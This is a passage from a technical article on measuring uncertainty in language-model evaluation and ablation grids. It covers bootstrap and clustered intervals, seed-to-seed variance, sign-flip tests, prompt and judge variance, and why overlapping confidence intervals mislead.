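- The **percentile** interval is +4 to +9.
- The **basic** interval flips this range around the estimate. The resampled gains ran up to 3 points too high and 2 points too low, so the basic method supposes that the measured gain could be wrong by the same amounts, which gives +3 to +8.
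- The **BCa** interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) reads off different percentiles from the usual 2.5th and 97.5th. It chooses them from the share of resampled gains that fall below the measured one and from how much the gain changes when single questions are left out.

Such methods can be compared by checking their coverage where the true value is known. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, did this with 19 models on each of 24 tasks, 12 in image classification and 12 in segmentation (outlining organs and tumours). They fitted a smooth distribution to each model's real results and treated it as the truth. For most settings, they drew 10,000 artificial test sets from it at each of several sizes, computed an interval from each set, and counted how many intervals contained the true score.

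The basic interval had the worst coverage in the large majority of settings. BCa often did best for means, especially with small samples and skewed scores. It failed badly for medians, and its coverage got worse as the sample grew. The BCa correction depends on how the estimate changes when single items are removed, and a median often doesn't change at all. The percentile interval was rarely the best but performed acceptably in the widest range of settings.

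All three bootstrap intervals were too narrow on very small samples. For the mean of a common overlap score on 10 images, they covered the true value 88–89% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the ordinary interval based on Student's t distribution. For accuracy on 10 images, coverage was 91% for the percentile method and 88% for BCa, but close to 95% for the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions. The advantages of the t and Wilson intervals mostly disappeared by 25 to 50 images. Some methods guarantee their coverage at any sample size, but the best-known one, based on Hoeffding's inequality, typically gave intervals more than three times as wide.

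Coverage approached 95% more slowly for macro-averaged metrics. Intervals for plain accuracy needed about 50 images to reach 94% coverage, and intervals for balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy of each class, needed about three times as many. Coverage also approached 95% more slowly when scores were skewed, and skew accounted for about half of the differences in speed.

André and colleagues studied the scores of single models, so applying their results to paired gains takes some judgement. For a cell with hundreds of questions and a reasonable number of disagreements, the percentile interval is a sensible default, and there is little reason to use the basic one. André and colleagues used 9,999 resamples, the default in SciPy. That number makes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles fall on actual resampled values. A single bootstrap took them seconds, so there is little reason to use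 fewer.

For a mean gain over thousands of questions, all three methods should give nearly symmetric and nearly identical intervals. The EXACT intervals, though, consistently extend slightly further below the gain than above it. For the smallest Qwen on RULER at trained lengths, the interval extends 1.57 points below and 1.35 above. Zhu and colleagues don't report the bootstrap variant or the number of resamples, so it is hard to tell why. The asymmetry is too small to affect any of their main conclusions.

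### Questions that come in groups

Everything so far assumes that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one problem into several languages. A model that misreads the passage may get all of its questions wrong. Statisticians call such a group of related questions a cluster.

Miller adapts clustered standard errors, a standard tool in the social sciences, to this problem. For paired differences the formula is

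SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² )

where d_ic is the difference on question i of cluster c, d̄ is the mean difference and n is the total number of questions. In each cluster, add up how far its questions deviate from the mean, then square the total. If the deviations within clusters are unrelated, they tend to cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they point the same way, the squared totals grow quickly.

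Suppose the 200 questions come from 40 passages with five questions each. The 18 questions that only A answers correctly fall in six passages, three in each, and the 8 that only B answers correctly fall in four passages, two in each. The gain is still 5 points, but the standard error rises from 2.5 to 4.1 points and the interval widens to about −3 to +13, so most of the benefit of pairing is lost.

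The exact test changes too. If A and B were equally good, a passage where A leads by three questions could as easily have been one where B leads by three. A cluster sign-flip test goes through all 1,024 ways of reversing the signs of the passages' differences and counts those where the overall difference is at least as large as the measured one, in either direction. There are 314 here, so the p-value is 0.31 instead of 0.08.

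Miller measured the effect on real benchmarks with Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H are reading-comprehension tests, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages. The last column shows the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio, which is the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
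|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H has more than three questions per passage but loses little precision, so cluster size alone doesn't determine the loss. These ratios are for single-model scores. In a paired comparison, some of a passage's difficulty affects both variants equally and cancels out, so the ratio may be smaller, and it has to be calculated from the differences.

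Step 2 of the bootstrap also needs to change, so that it draws whole clusters, with all of their questions, instead of single questions. In *New Evidence, Same Choice*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) test whether models that read images can choose a useful physics experiment. Their 576 decisions come from 144 sets of physical parameters, with four decisions per set, and they resample the sets.

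In long-context grids, clusters can span several cells because a benchmark may place the same question in texts of different lengths. Resampling each length separately treats one question at 4K and at 8K as two independent questions. Resampling whole questions, with each question's results at every length kept together, avoids this.

It is unclear how much this affects the EXACT intervals. Each of RULER's 11 tasks has 500 examples. For LLaMA-3.1-8B at trained lengths, the row averages scores over ten context lengths, giving about 88%. By Wang's rule, 5,500 independent examples would give an interval of about ±0.85 points, and 55,000 (a fresh 500 at every length) would give about ±0.27. The printed interval is ±0.84. Either the benchmark has 500 examples per task in total, or the intervals already allow for some dependence between lengths. The paper's other appendix gives a narrower interval,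 about ±0.54, as it does for this model's +6.54 gain on NoLiMa. A different unit of resampling could explain the difference, and readers could check this if the paper named the unit.

Clustered methods need a fair number of clusters. In one of Dong's studies, the items came from four datasets, too few to resample as clusters, so Dong resampled items within each dataset and stated that no interval covered the variation between datasets.

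### Random answers and the choice of questions

A model's score varies with the choice of questions and, when the model samples its answers, with the randomness of that sampling. Wang calls these data noise and prediction noise, though "question noise" and "answer noise" are plainer names. The score's total variance is the sum of the two variances.

Repeating an evaluation on the same questions reveals only answer noise. Wang gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which A gets 50 right and B gets 52, both with fixed answers. Repeating the evaluation would give the same scores every time, with no visible noise. But each count has a standard deviation of about 5 questions from the choice of questions alone, so B's lead of 2 means little. A ± computed from three evaluation runs of the same model misses this variation, and so does a training curve that repeatedly scores a model on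 one benchmark.

Pairing and averaging reduce different parts of the noise. Pairing cancels the difficulty that the two models share, which is question noise. It can't cancel the randomness in their answers, because each model samples independently. Averaging several answers per question reduces answer noise and leaves question noise alone. Wang illustrates the combination with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two typical models that each solve about half of them:

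| Comparison | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold to 8 points, because each reduces only one of the two kinds of noise. Using both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. The last column gives the smallest measured difference that reaches p < 0.05. The minimum detectable effect at 80% power is about 1.43 times as large.

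For most of the benchmarks and model pairs that Wang measured, answer noise was larger than question noise once the comparison was paired. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, question noise was typically less than half as large as answer noise. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, tested on 500 software-repair tasks, it was about a sixth as large. In that case, averaging 36 answers per question would cut the standard error to about a quarter of its single-answer value. Ablation variants are often this closely related, so authors who sample answers and expect a small gain will usually do better to collect more answers per question before looking for more questions.

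Wang also applies averaging to the software-repair comparison, where one run was ahead of the other throughout training. An unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference, and a paired one put the gain at 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gain to 3.5 standard errors. The averaged result describes that stretch of training, so it supports a slightly different claim from one about the final checkpoint.

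The calculation barely changes when each variant answers every question several times. You can average each variant's scores on a question, take the difference between variants on each question, and apply the paired formula or bootstrap to those differences. Their spread across questions already includes question noise and the answer noise left after averaging, so neither needs a separate term. Treating every answer as its own question would be wrong, because answers to the same question form a cluster.

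Greedy decoding, which EXACT uses, makes repeated answers identical but doesn't necessarily make the score more precise. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging many sampled answers leaves a variance of 1/12 per question. Greedy decoding raises it to 1/4 because every chance above one half becomes a certain success and every chance below it a certain failure. Sampling one answer per question also gives a variance of 1/4, but sampling more answers reduces it, whereas repeating greedy decoding doesn't. Intervals from resampled questions include this variance, so greedy decoding doesn't make the EXACT intervals too narrow.

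### Signs that an interval has failed

Some intervals are visibly wrong, such as one running from 0 to 0 for a gain. An interval with no width means that every resample gave the same value. In an ablation, the code may have ignored the setting or evaluated one checkpoint twice, so those are the first things to check.

If the two variants did score the same on all 200 questions, their true accuracies could still differ. A common rule of thumb is that when something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 200 questions that is 1.5%, so a gain or loss of up to about 1.5 points remains possible. André and colleagues note that in their simulations, a single-point interval can even appear to have 100% coverage because the score never varies, yet it leaves out the uncertainty about results that the sample does not contain.

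Some published tables contain zero-width intervals. Saha and colleagues report a score of 50.0% for one model, with an interval from 50.0 to 50.0. The score counts decisions that leave the model with enough evidence to answer. The model almost always stopped without a further experiment, and half of the questions were designed to need none, so every resample gave exactly half. The score reflects the test's design more than the model's ability. Nguyen and colleagues report a score of 1.00 with an interval from 1.00 to 1.00. Every weak paper in their sample drew more comments than every strong one, so no resample of those papers can contain an exception, though another set of papers easily could.

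A bound of exactly zero is a subtler sign. Suppose A alone is right on 3 of 200 questions and B alone on none. No resample can show a negative gain, because no question favours B, and about 5% of resamples contain none of the 3. The percentile interval runs from 0.0 to +3.5, which looks borderline significant, but the exact p-value is 0.25. If A alone is right on 5 questions instead of 3, the interval runs from +0.5 to +5.0 and excludes zero, but the exact p-value is 0.0625. Saha and colleagues report a change of +0.3 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.0, when they redrew the images for one model. This is a net change of one decision in 288.

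Dong treats a zero bound of this kind as an artefact when all the disagreements point one way, and normally replaces the interval with one from another method. The exception is a study that had registered the bootstrap in advance. The study's gain was 28.1 points, with an interval of +7.7 to +51.4, and all the changes were in one direction. The exact cluster test gave p = 0.0625, the value for five problems that all change the same way (2 × ½⁵). Five clusters can't reach 0.05 even when they all agree, so the interval makes the evidence look considerably stronger than it is.

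A zero bound can also be harmless. In the first example, with 18 disagreements against 8, the bootstrap's lower end falls at 0.0 because the gain moves in steps of half a point. You can tell the cases apart by looking at the two counts.

The remaining failure makes the interval too narrow and leaves no other sign. Evaluation logs often have one row per answer, so code that resamples rows treats repeated measurements as new questions. Kong (2026) avoids this in *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration*, which predicts the growth of lesions in medical scans. Kong trained models with ten seeds and tested each on the same 38 lesions from 26 patients, giving 380 predictions. Instead of treating these as independent, the bootstrap resamples the 26 patients with all of their lesions, and it uses the same resampled patients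 for both methods in a comparison. Kong reports the variation between seeds separately. If the ten seeds had produced identical predictions, resampling the 380 rows would have made the intervals about three times too narrow.

A reader can catch this error by comparing the number of units the code resamples with the number of separate questions, passages or patients. If the first number is larger, the interval is probably too narrow.

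When the design is unusual, an author can test the interval by simulation before relying on it. Dong generated artificial datasets with a known true rate and the same clusters as the real data, computed an interval from each, and counted how often it contained the true rate. This required no model calls. The percentile bootstrap over 56 programming problems covered the true rate close to 95% of the time at the rates that mattered most for the paper, but only about 80% of the time when the true rate was 3%. A paired comparison of two variants that rarely disagree relies on similarly small counts. Dong also tested two other interval methods for paired differences, which had nominal coverage of 95% but actual coverage of 41.6% and 7.5%, and used neither.

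## Measuring how much the score moves between training runs

A bootstrap over test questions scores the same two trained models in every resample. If variant A happened to start from favorable initial weights, it has that advantage in all 9,999 resamples, so the interval can't show how much the score depends on the initial weights.

Such an interval covers only the question term, ω²/n, in the earlier formula for the squared standard error of a gain, τ²/S + ω²/n. Estimating τ requires training repeatedly with different seeds, which set the starting values of any new weights and the order of the training data. Recent estimates of the seed's effect on the score range from a tenth of a point to several points.

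### One recipe, three seeds

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned open language models to reason in Greek. Accuracy hardly changed on their test of 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, commonsense and logic. The best of 15 variants scored 76.5, compared with 77.2 for the original model. For several weeks they blamed the training data, and they built five more datasets.

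Then they retrained one configuration of the largest model, Qwen3.6, which has 36 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion of them for each token. They kept the data, settings and number of steps the same and changed only the seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of the adapters (small trainable matrices that the method adds to a frozen model).

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
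|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The scores span 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Every data or recipe effect that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been interpreting was smaller than this range, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. In another control, training on 15,607 examples chosen for their well-structured reasoning gave a score of 69.5, and training on the same number chosen at random gave 69.0.

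The sampling error for a test of this size is ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% margin, the standard deviation is about 1.7 points, so the standard deviation from the seed is about 2.5 times as large as that from the choice of questions. Adding the two variances gives a margin of about ±9 points for estimating the recipe's average score from a single run.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that two scores near 76 and one near 69 look more like an occasional failure than symmetric noise. The logic questions have three possible answers (true, false and unknown), and the logic score averages the accuracy on each. In one variant, changing the seed cut accuracy on "true" items from 84.7% to 17.3% because the model answered "unknown" instead. If the overall average weights the three subjects equally, logic accounts for about 6.9 points of the 7.5-point gap between seeds 42 and 43. If a recipe fails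 like this in one run out of three, three seeds will show no failure about 30% of the time.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos then calculated how many seeds a reliable comparison would need, using the standard formula for two groups of independent runs:

n ≥ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)²

Here n is the number of seeds per variant, σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference. The factor of 2 allows for noise in both variants' averages. As in the formula for questions, z₁ is 1.96, but z₂ rises to 1.28 for 90% power. The largest effect they found by comparing single runs was 6.3 points. With σ at 4.4, the term in brackets is 3.24 × 4.4 / 6.3, or 2.26, and twice its square is 10.2, so each variant needs about 11 seeds. Detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They didn't have the resources to run even 11. At the 80% power used for questions, the numbers would be 8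 and 30.

These numbers are rough because three runs give a very imprecise estimate of σ. The 95% interval for σ is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the formula gives anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds for the 6.3-point effect.

One accuracy effect did survive. Six of the project's 15 variants had trained only on reasoning examples, and the other nine had then continued on a mix that included ordinary conversations. The reasoning-only models averaged 73.6 and the others 66.7. A permutation test counts how many ways of dividing the same 15 scores into groups of six and nine produce a gap at least this large. The reported p-value of 0.0008 corresponds to about four of the 5,005 possible divisions. The variants also used different versions of the data. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos reshuffled scores only within each version, only 16 arrangements were possible and the p-value rose to 0.125. The effect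 is probably real, but a balanced set of runs would have been stronger evidence than runs accumulated over a project.

Other measurements varied little between the three seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. So τ depends on the metric as well as the recipe, and each kind of score in a table needs its own estimate of τ.

### Evidence from pretraining

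Results from fine-tuning a 36-billion-parameter model on a small dataset may not apply to pretraining, where the evidence is mixed. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) found that random initialization or data order can change accuracy by 2–4% when models with 1.3 billion parameters train on 100 billion tokens. A 2% gain from a new architecture at this scale may therefore be noise. For this reason, Allen-Zhu compared architectures mainly on synthetic tasks, which each test one skill and show much clearer differences.

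Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, report far less noise. Their method puts the source web address in front of each document for the first 90% of training. On a 1.6-billion-parameter model, it raised the average over ten tasks from 55.7 to 56.7. They ran each experiment once, but for reference they finished training the baseline three times from its 90% point, each time on a different set of data. The averages were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, a standard deviation of 0.1. Single tasks varied more, up to 0.9 points.

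This design probably understates the noise, so the 0.1 is best read as a lower bound. The three runs shared their initial weights and their first 144 billion tokens, so any random effects from that stage are the same in all three. Under the published schedule, the learning rate had fallen to about 12% of its peak when the runs separated, which left the weights little room to diverge.

In a larger experiment, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*) trained ten models of 7 billion parameters from scratch on 210 billion tokens. The models saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.21 points on HellaSwag (10,042 questions), 0.57 on MMLU (14,042) and 2.15 on COPA (100).

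They conclude that seed variation is generally well below the 95% interval over test questions. But their table compares one standard deviation for seeds with 1.96 standard errors for questions. Multiplying the seed figures by 1.96 as well makes seed variation larger on five of the 14 rows, including MMLU (±1.1 for seeds, ±0.7 for questions).

The last estimate comes from a study of pre-pretraining, a brief warm-up on synthetic sequences, such as interleaved brackets, before ordinary training. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without the warm-up, using three seeds that changed both the initial weights and the data order. The baseline's average scores over ten tasks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for the three seeds, and the warm-up raised them by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7.

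| Study | Training | What differed between runs | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Fine-tuning, 36B parameters | Adapter initialization and data order | SD 4.4 (average of three subjects) |
| Allen-Zhu | Pretraining, 1.3B | Initialization or data order | Swings of 2–4% |
| Madaan and colleagues | Pretraining, 7B | Initialization only | SD 0.2 to 2.2 (single benchmarks) |
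| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Pretraining, 3B | Initialization and data order | SD 0.25 (baseline average of ten tasks) |
| Gao and colleagues | Pretraining, 1.6B | Data in the last tenth of training | SD 0.1 (average of ten tasks) |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement arises only because a swing and a standard deviation measure spread differently. A swing is the gap between the best and worst runs, and it grows with the number of runs. With ten runs and normally distributed noise, the expected swing is about three standard deviations, so a swing of 2–4 points would fit a standard deviation of around 1 point.

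Averaging explains much of the rest. In the experiment of Gao and colleagues, the ten tasks had standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.9. If their fluctuations were independent, the average of all ten would have a standard deviation of about 0.16, which is close to the 0.1 they measured. A ten-task average can therefore have a low standard deviation even when every task's score is noisy, so the low figure doesn't support a claim about a single task. Larger benchmarks also reduce noise. Two equally good training runs can still get different questions right, which matters much more on COPA's 100 questions than on HellaSwag's 10,042.

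The test format also affects how much scores vary between seeds. Madaan and colleagues tested MMLU in the usual format, where the model picks a letter, and in one where it scores the text of each answer. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.57 with letters and 0.22 with answer texts. With letters, their models were still close to guessing. The Greek models had a related weakness. With one seed, 41% of their answers lacked the requested final line.

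Training details may matter as well. Yamaguchi and colleagues used about 2 million tokens per update, which averages out the randomness of individual examples, and they suggest this is why their gains were so steady. The Greek fine-tuning used 32 examples per update. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so an author has to measure τ for each new grid.

### Paired seeds and the sign-flip test

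The easiest improvement is to train both variants with the same set of seeds, so that each pair starts from the same weights and sees the same data in the same order, and then analyse the difference within each pair. In the pre-pretraining study, the paired differences have a standard deviation of about 0.12, compared with the roughly 0.3 that the two variants' separate scores imply for an unpaired difference.

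Pairing can't help when the variants have little in common, for instance when they have different architectures and can't start from the same weights. It then tends to make the interval somewhat wider. With three paired differences, the multiplier from Student's t distribution is 4.30, because three values give a poor estimate of the spread. With two separate groups of three runs, the multiplier is 2.78.

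For the three pre-pretraining gains, the mean is 1.83 and the standard error is 0.067, so the 95% interval runs from about +1.5 to +2.1. The interval assumes roughly bell-shaped noise. Three values are too few to check this, and the Greek runs make it doubtful for fine-tuning.

The sign-flip test avoids that assumption. It works as it did for passages, except that it reverses the signs of the per-seed differences. When every seed favours the same variant, only the measured pattern and its mirror image give an average that far from zero. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/2ˢ for S seeds:

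| Paired seeds | Sign patterns | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 |

No result from three seeds can be significant at 0.05 under this test. The gains of +1.9, +1.9 and +1.7 have a p-value of 0.25, and so would gains of +19, +19 and +17. Xin's four paired seeds for scaled weight decay all favoured the new method, which gives a p-value of 0.125, the lowest possible with four seeds.

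Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, built a protocol around this test for authors who can do only a few runs. It combines paired seeds, a BCa bootstrap interval and a sign-flip test on the per-seed differences. Du tried it on two image-classification datasets and one news-article dataset, in scenarios with no gain, a small gain and a medium gain. Single runs and unpaired t-tests often made differences of 0.6 to 2.0 points look significant, but Du's protocol never found a significant difference with three seeds.

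In the conclusion to *When +1% Is Not Enough*, Du defends this conservatism as a feature. It does prevent false positives, but with three seeds the sign-flip test also cannot detect a real effect, however large. An author who wants to use the test should plan for at least six paired seeds. With three, it is more informative to print the three differences and the t interval, and to word the claim as "all three seeds favoured the new method, by 1.7 to 1.9 points".

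### Resampling seeds and questions together

Seeds and questions are both samples, and an interval for a recipe should allow for both. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, extended the bootstrap to do this. They trained 25 copies of BERT, a widely used language model of the time, with different initial weights and data orders, and called their procedure the Multi-Bootstrap. For two variants with paired seeds, it works as follows:

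1. For each variant, make a table with one row per seed and one column per test question, holding that model's score on that question.
2. Draw as many seeds as there are, with replacement.
3. Draw as many questions as there are, with replacement. Use this one draw of questions for every seed.
4. Average the drawn scores for each variant, with the same seeds and questions for both, and subtract one average from the other.
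5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times or more, and read the interval off the resampled differences.

If the variants don't share seeds, the only change is to draw the seeds separately for each variant in step 2. If each pretrained model has several fine-tuning runs, Sellam and colleagues average over those runs within each drawn seed.

The case study measures gender bias in systems that decide which person a pronoun refers to. The bias score is the correlation, across 60 occupations, between a system's preferences and the real share of women or men in each job. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across models trained with the same BERT recipe. Further training on text with swapped pronouns lowered the average from 0.42 to 0.26, and the paired Multi-Bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.001 for this drop.

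They then asked whether it helps to use the swapped text from the very beginning of training. This required 25 new models, so the comparison was unpaired. The bias score fell by a further 0.064, with these one-sided p-values:

| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |

An author who resampled only the 25 seeds would have reported a clear improvement. That result would probably hold for new models tested on the same 60 occupations, but might well not for other occupations.

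The Multi-Bootstrap needs a reasonable number of seeds because its guarantee holds only when there are many seeds and many questions. With three seeds, the chance of drawing the lowest one three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. A 95% percentile interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so if it resamples only the seeds, it runs from the lowest difference to the highest. For symmetric noise, such an interval covers the true value 75% of the time.

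With few seeds, it is safer to use a formula that combines two standard errors. One is the standard error across the per-seed gains. The other is the ordinary paired standard error across questions, computed after averaging each question's gain over the seeds. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares. It is slightly too large because it counts a little of the noise twice, and the t multiplier for the number of seeds makes the interval more cautious still.

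### Grids that cost too much to repeat

Repeating a whole grid often takes too much compute. The 3-billion-parameter experiments of Yamaguchi and colleagues alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens, and one training run of 21 billion tokens took about 1,136 GPU hours. They ran nearly every cell once and repeated one, the 3-billion-parameter model on the Marin data mixture, because their conclusions relied on it most.

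The warm-up's gain on the ten-task average hardly changed across the three seeds, but its effect on two other tests changed sign. On BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement, the effect was −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9. On a test of copying a list from earlier in the text, the warm-up helped in two seeds and hurt in the third. The repeated cell therefore supports the claim of better general performance, and it is a reason to distrust small BLiMP differences anywhere in the grid.

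It can also give a rough threshold for the cells with a single run. The three average gains have a standard deviation of about 0.12, and multiplying it by 4.30 gives a margin of about ±0.5 points for a single pair of runs. Nine of the twelve combinations of model size and data mixture gained at least 0.6, which is more than the margin. The other three changed by +0.3, 0.0 and −0.5, which the seed alone might produce.

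This threshold assumes that τ is the same in every cell. That is plausible for other data mixtures at the same model size and training length, less plausible for smaller models, and unsupported for another metric or another kind of training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos likewise warn that applying their 7.7-point range to other model families is an assumption. The estimate of τ from three seeds is also imprecise. Its 95% interval reaches about 0.7 points, and a τ that large would put the threshold for a single run well above 1 point.

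The choice of cell to rerun matters too, because the largest of several noisy gains is likely to be an overestimate. Marin had the largest gain of any mixture at 3 billion parameters, but its extra seeds gave +1.9 and +1.7, so there is little sign of an overestimate here. An author with enough compute for four extra pairs of runs may do better to add one pair to each of four cells, including the smallest and largest models. The variance estimate for a cell with two pairs is half the squared difference between their gains, and the author can average these estimates over cells. This estimates τ as precisely as four extra pairs in one cell would, and it lets the author check whether small models are noisier than large ones.

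Variation between checkpoints of a single run can't replace variation between seeds, because the checkpoints share the same initial weights and most of their training data. A run that started badly can therefore look stable. Yamaguchi and colleagues evaluated every run at six points in the second half of training and called a gain stable if its mean exceeded its standard deviation over those points. Averaging over checkpoints is still worthwhile, since on BLiMP the direction of the effect differed between the final checkpoint and the six-checkpoint average in half of the 12 combinations. In one extended run on web text, the warmed-up model was 0.7 points worse than the baseline on BLiMP after 84 billion tokens and 15.5 points worse after 100 billion. With only one run, we can't tell whether the larger gap was an accident or an effect of the warm-up.

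A grid of single runs still contains some replication, because each model size is a separate training run. EXACT raised the measured score of all seven models on NoLiMa at trained lengths. If the weighting had no effect on any model and the seven comparisons were independent, the chance that all seven differences would have the same sign is 2/2⁷, or about 0.016. This is decent evidence that the seed didn't produce the whole pattern, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in any single row, such as the +0.91 gain on Qwen2.5-7B.

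### Prompts and automated judges

Running more seeds can't reveal an error that every run shares. All 12 fine-tuned models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos checked scored lower than the original model on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points, which looked like forgetting replicated across runs. When they asked 300 of the same questions again and requested only the letter of the answer, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the original. They could still answer the questions but scored worse when they wrote at length.

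The wording of the prompt is a choice from many reasonable wordings. So is the judge, the language model that many benchmarks use to grade free-form answers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats these choices as further sources of error. Leaving out the interaction terms, the variance of an average score is

σ²_question/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_judge/M

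for N questions, V prompt wordings and M judges. Adding questions shrinks only the first term. If a paper uses one prompt and one judge, the other two terms stay at full size however large the benchmark is.

Adding questions doesn't reduce the variation from prompt wording, so the usual interval becomes less trustworthy as the benchmark grows. On MMLU, Messing measured accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% with four wordings of the same prompt, which is consistent with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. With 1,000 questions, the ordinary 95% interval is about ±2.3 points, and with that much prompt variation it covers the average over prompts about 91% of the time. With 10,000 questions, the interval shrinks to ±0.7 points and its coverage falls to about 64%. Messing's simulations show the same decline.

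The choice of judge model can affect scores much more than the wording of its instructions. Messing analysed 141 answers from four chatbots to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judge models graded each answer. Differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular answers added another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5% by itself. In this application and in one on political text, the ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions, instead of one of each, cut the projected standard error by 49% but took nine times as many judge calls. Using five versions, three judges and eight repetitions took 120 times as many calls and cut the error by only another 5%.

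In an ablation grid, both variants normally face the same prompt and judge, so a harsh judge lowers both scores and much of the effect cancels. The gain can still be distorted if a prompt or judge favours one variant, for example if a judge gives longer answers higher scores and one variant writes more. A small pilot can measure this by computing the gain in one cell under three or four prompt wordings and two or three judges. If the gain changes by more than the seed noise, averaging over several prompts or judges will improve the grid more than adding another thousand questions.

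The wordings in such a pilot should all use the same task and answer format. Changing the format can alter what the test measures, so results under different formats belong in separate columns. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked the original model to answer the logic questions with only a letter, its score fell to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

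## What overlapping intervals show, and how to claim that two rows are equal

If the 95% intervals of two rows don't overlap, the difference between the rows is significant. If they do overlap, the difference may or may not be significant, and no amount of overlap shows that the rows are equal. Readers who compare rows by eye are therefore mistaken when they take overlap as a tie.

### How far the intervals of two different rows can overlap

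If two rows have independent scores with the same standard error s, each 95% interval extends 1.96s on either side, so the intervals stop overlapping when the scores are 3.92s apart. The standard error of the difference is √(s² + s²), or 1.41s, so the difference becomes significant at the 0.05 level at 1.96 × 1.41s, or 2.77s. When the scores are between 2.77s and 3.92s apart, the intervals overlap but the difference is still significant. The p-value is about 0.006 when the intervals just touch, so a reader who requires a gap between them is using a threshold of about 0.006 instead of 0.05.

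MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, found the same result by simulation. In a typical scenario, they drew 10,000 pairs of samples from one population, and the two 95% intervals overlapped in 99.5% of the pairs. Using non-overlap as a test therefore gave a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Unequal standard errors change little. If one is 25% larger than the other, the difference between the estimates becomes significant at 3.1 times the smaller standard error, but the intervals overlap until the difference reaches 4.4 times.

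The rows of an ablation grid are usually evaluated on the same questions, which makes overlap even less informative. If the two scores have a correlation of r, the standard error of their difference is s√(2(1−r)). With r = 0.8, that is 0.63s, and a difference becomes significant at 1.24s, less than a third of the distance at which the intervals separate. In the 200-question example, the two models' separate intervals run from 63.6% to 76.4% and from 58.4% to 71.6%. They overlap by 8 points, yet the paired interval for the difference narrowly excludes zero.

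Schenker and Gentleman (2001) found that more than 60 articles in 22 health-science journals made this mistake by using or recommending the overlap test. A journal editorial, *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* (Fisher, 2026), still warns authors against reading overlap as "no difference".

Armstrong and Poirier (2025), in *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals*, examined a published chart from an experiment in which Americans chose which of two students should receive a scholarship. The chart allowed 30 comparisons between groups of respondents, and judging by whether the 95% intervals overlapped gave the wrong answer in seven of them.

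### Bars that readers can compare by eye

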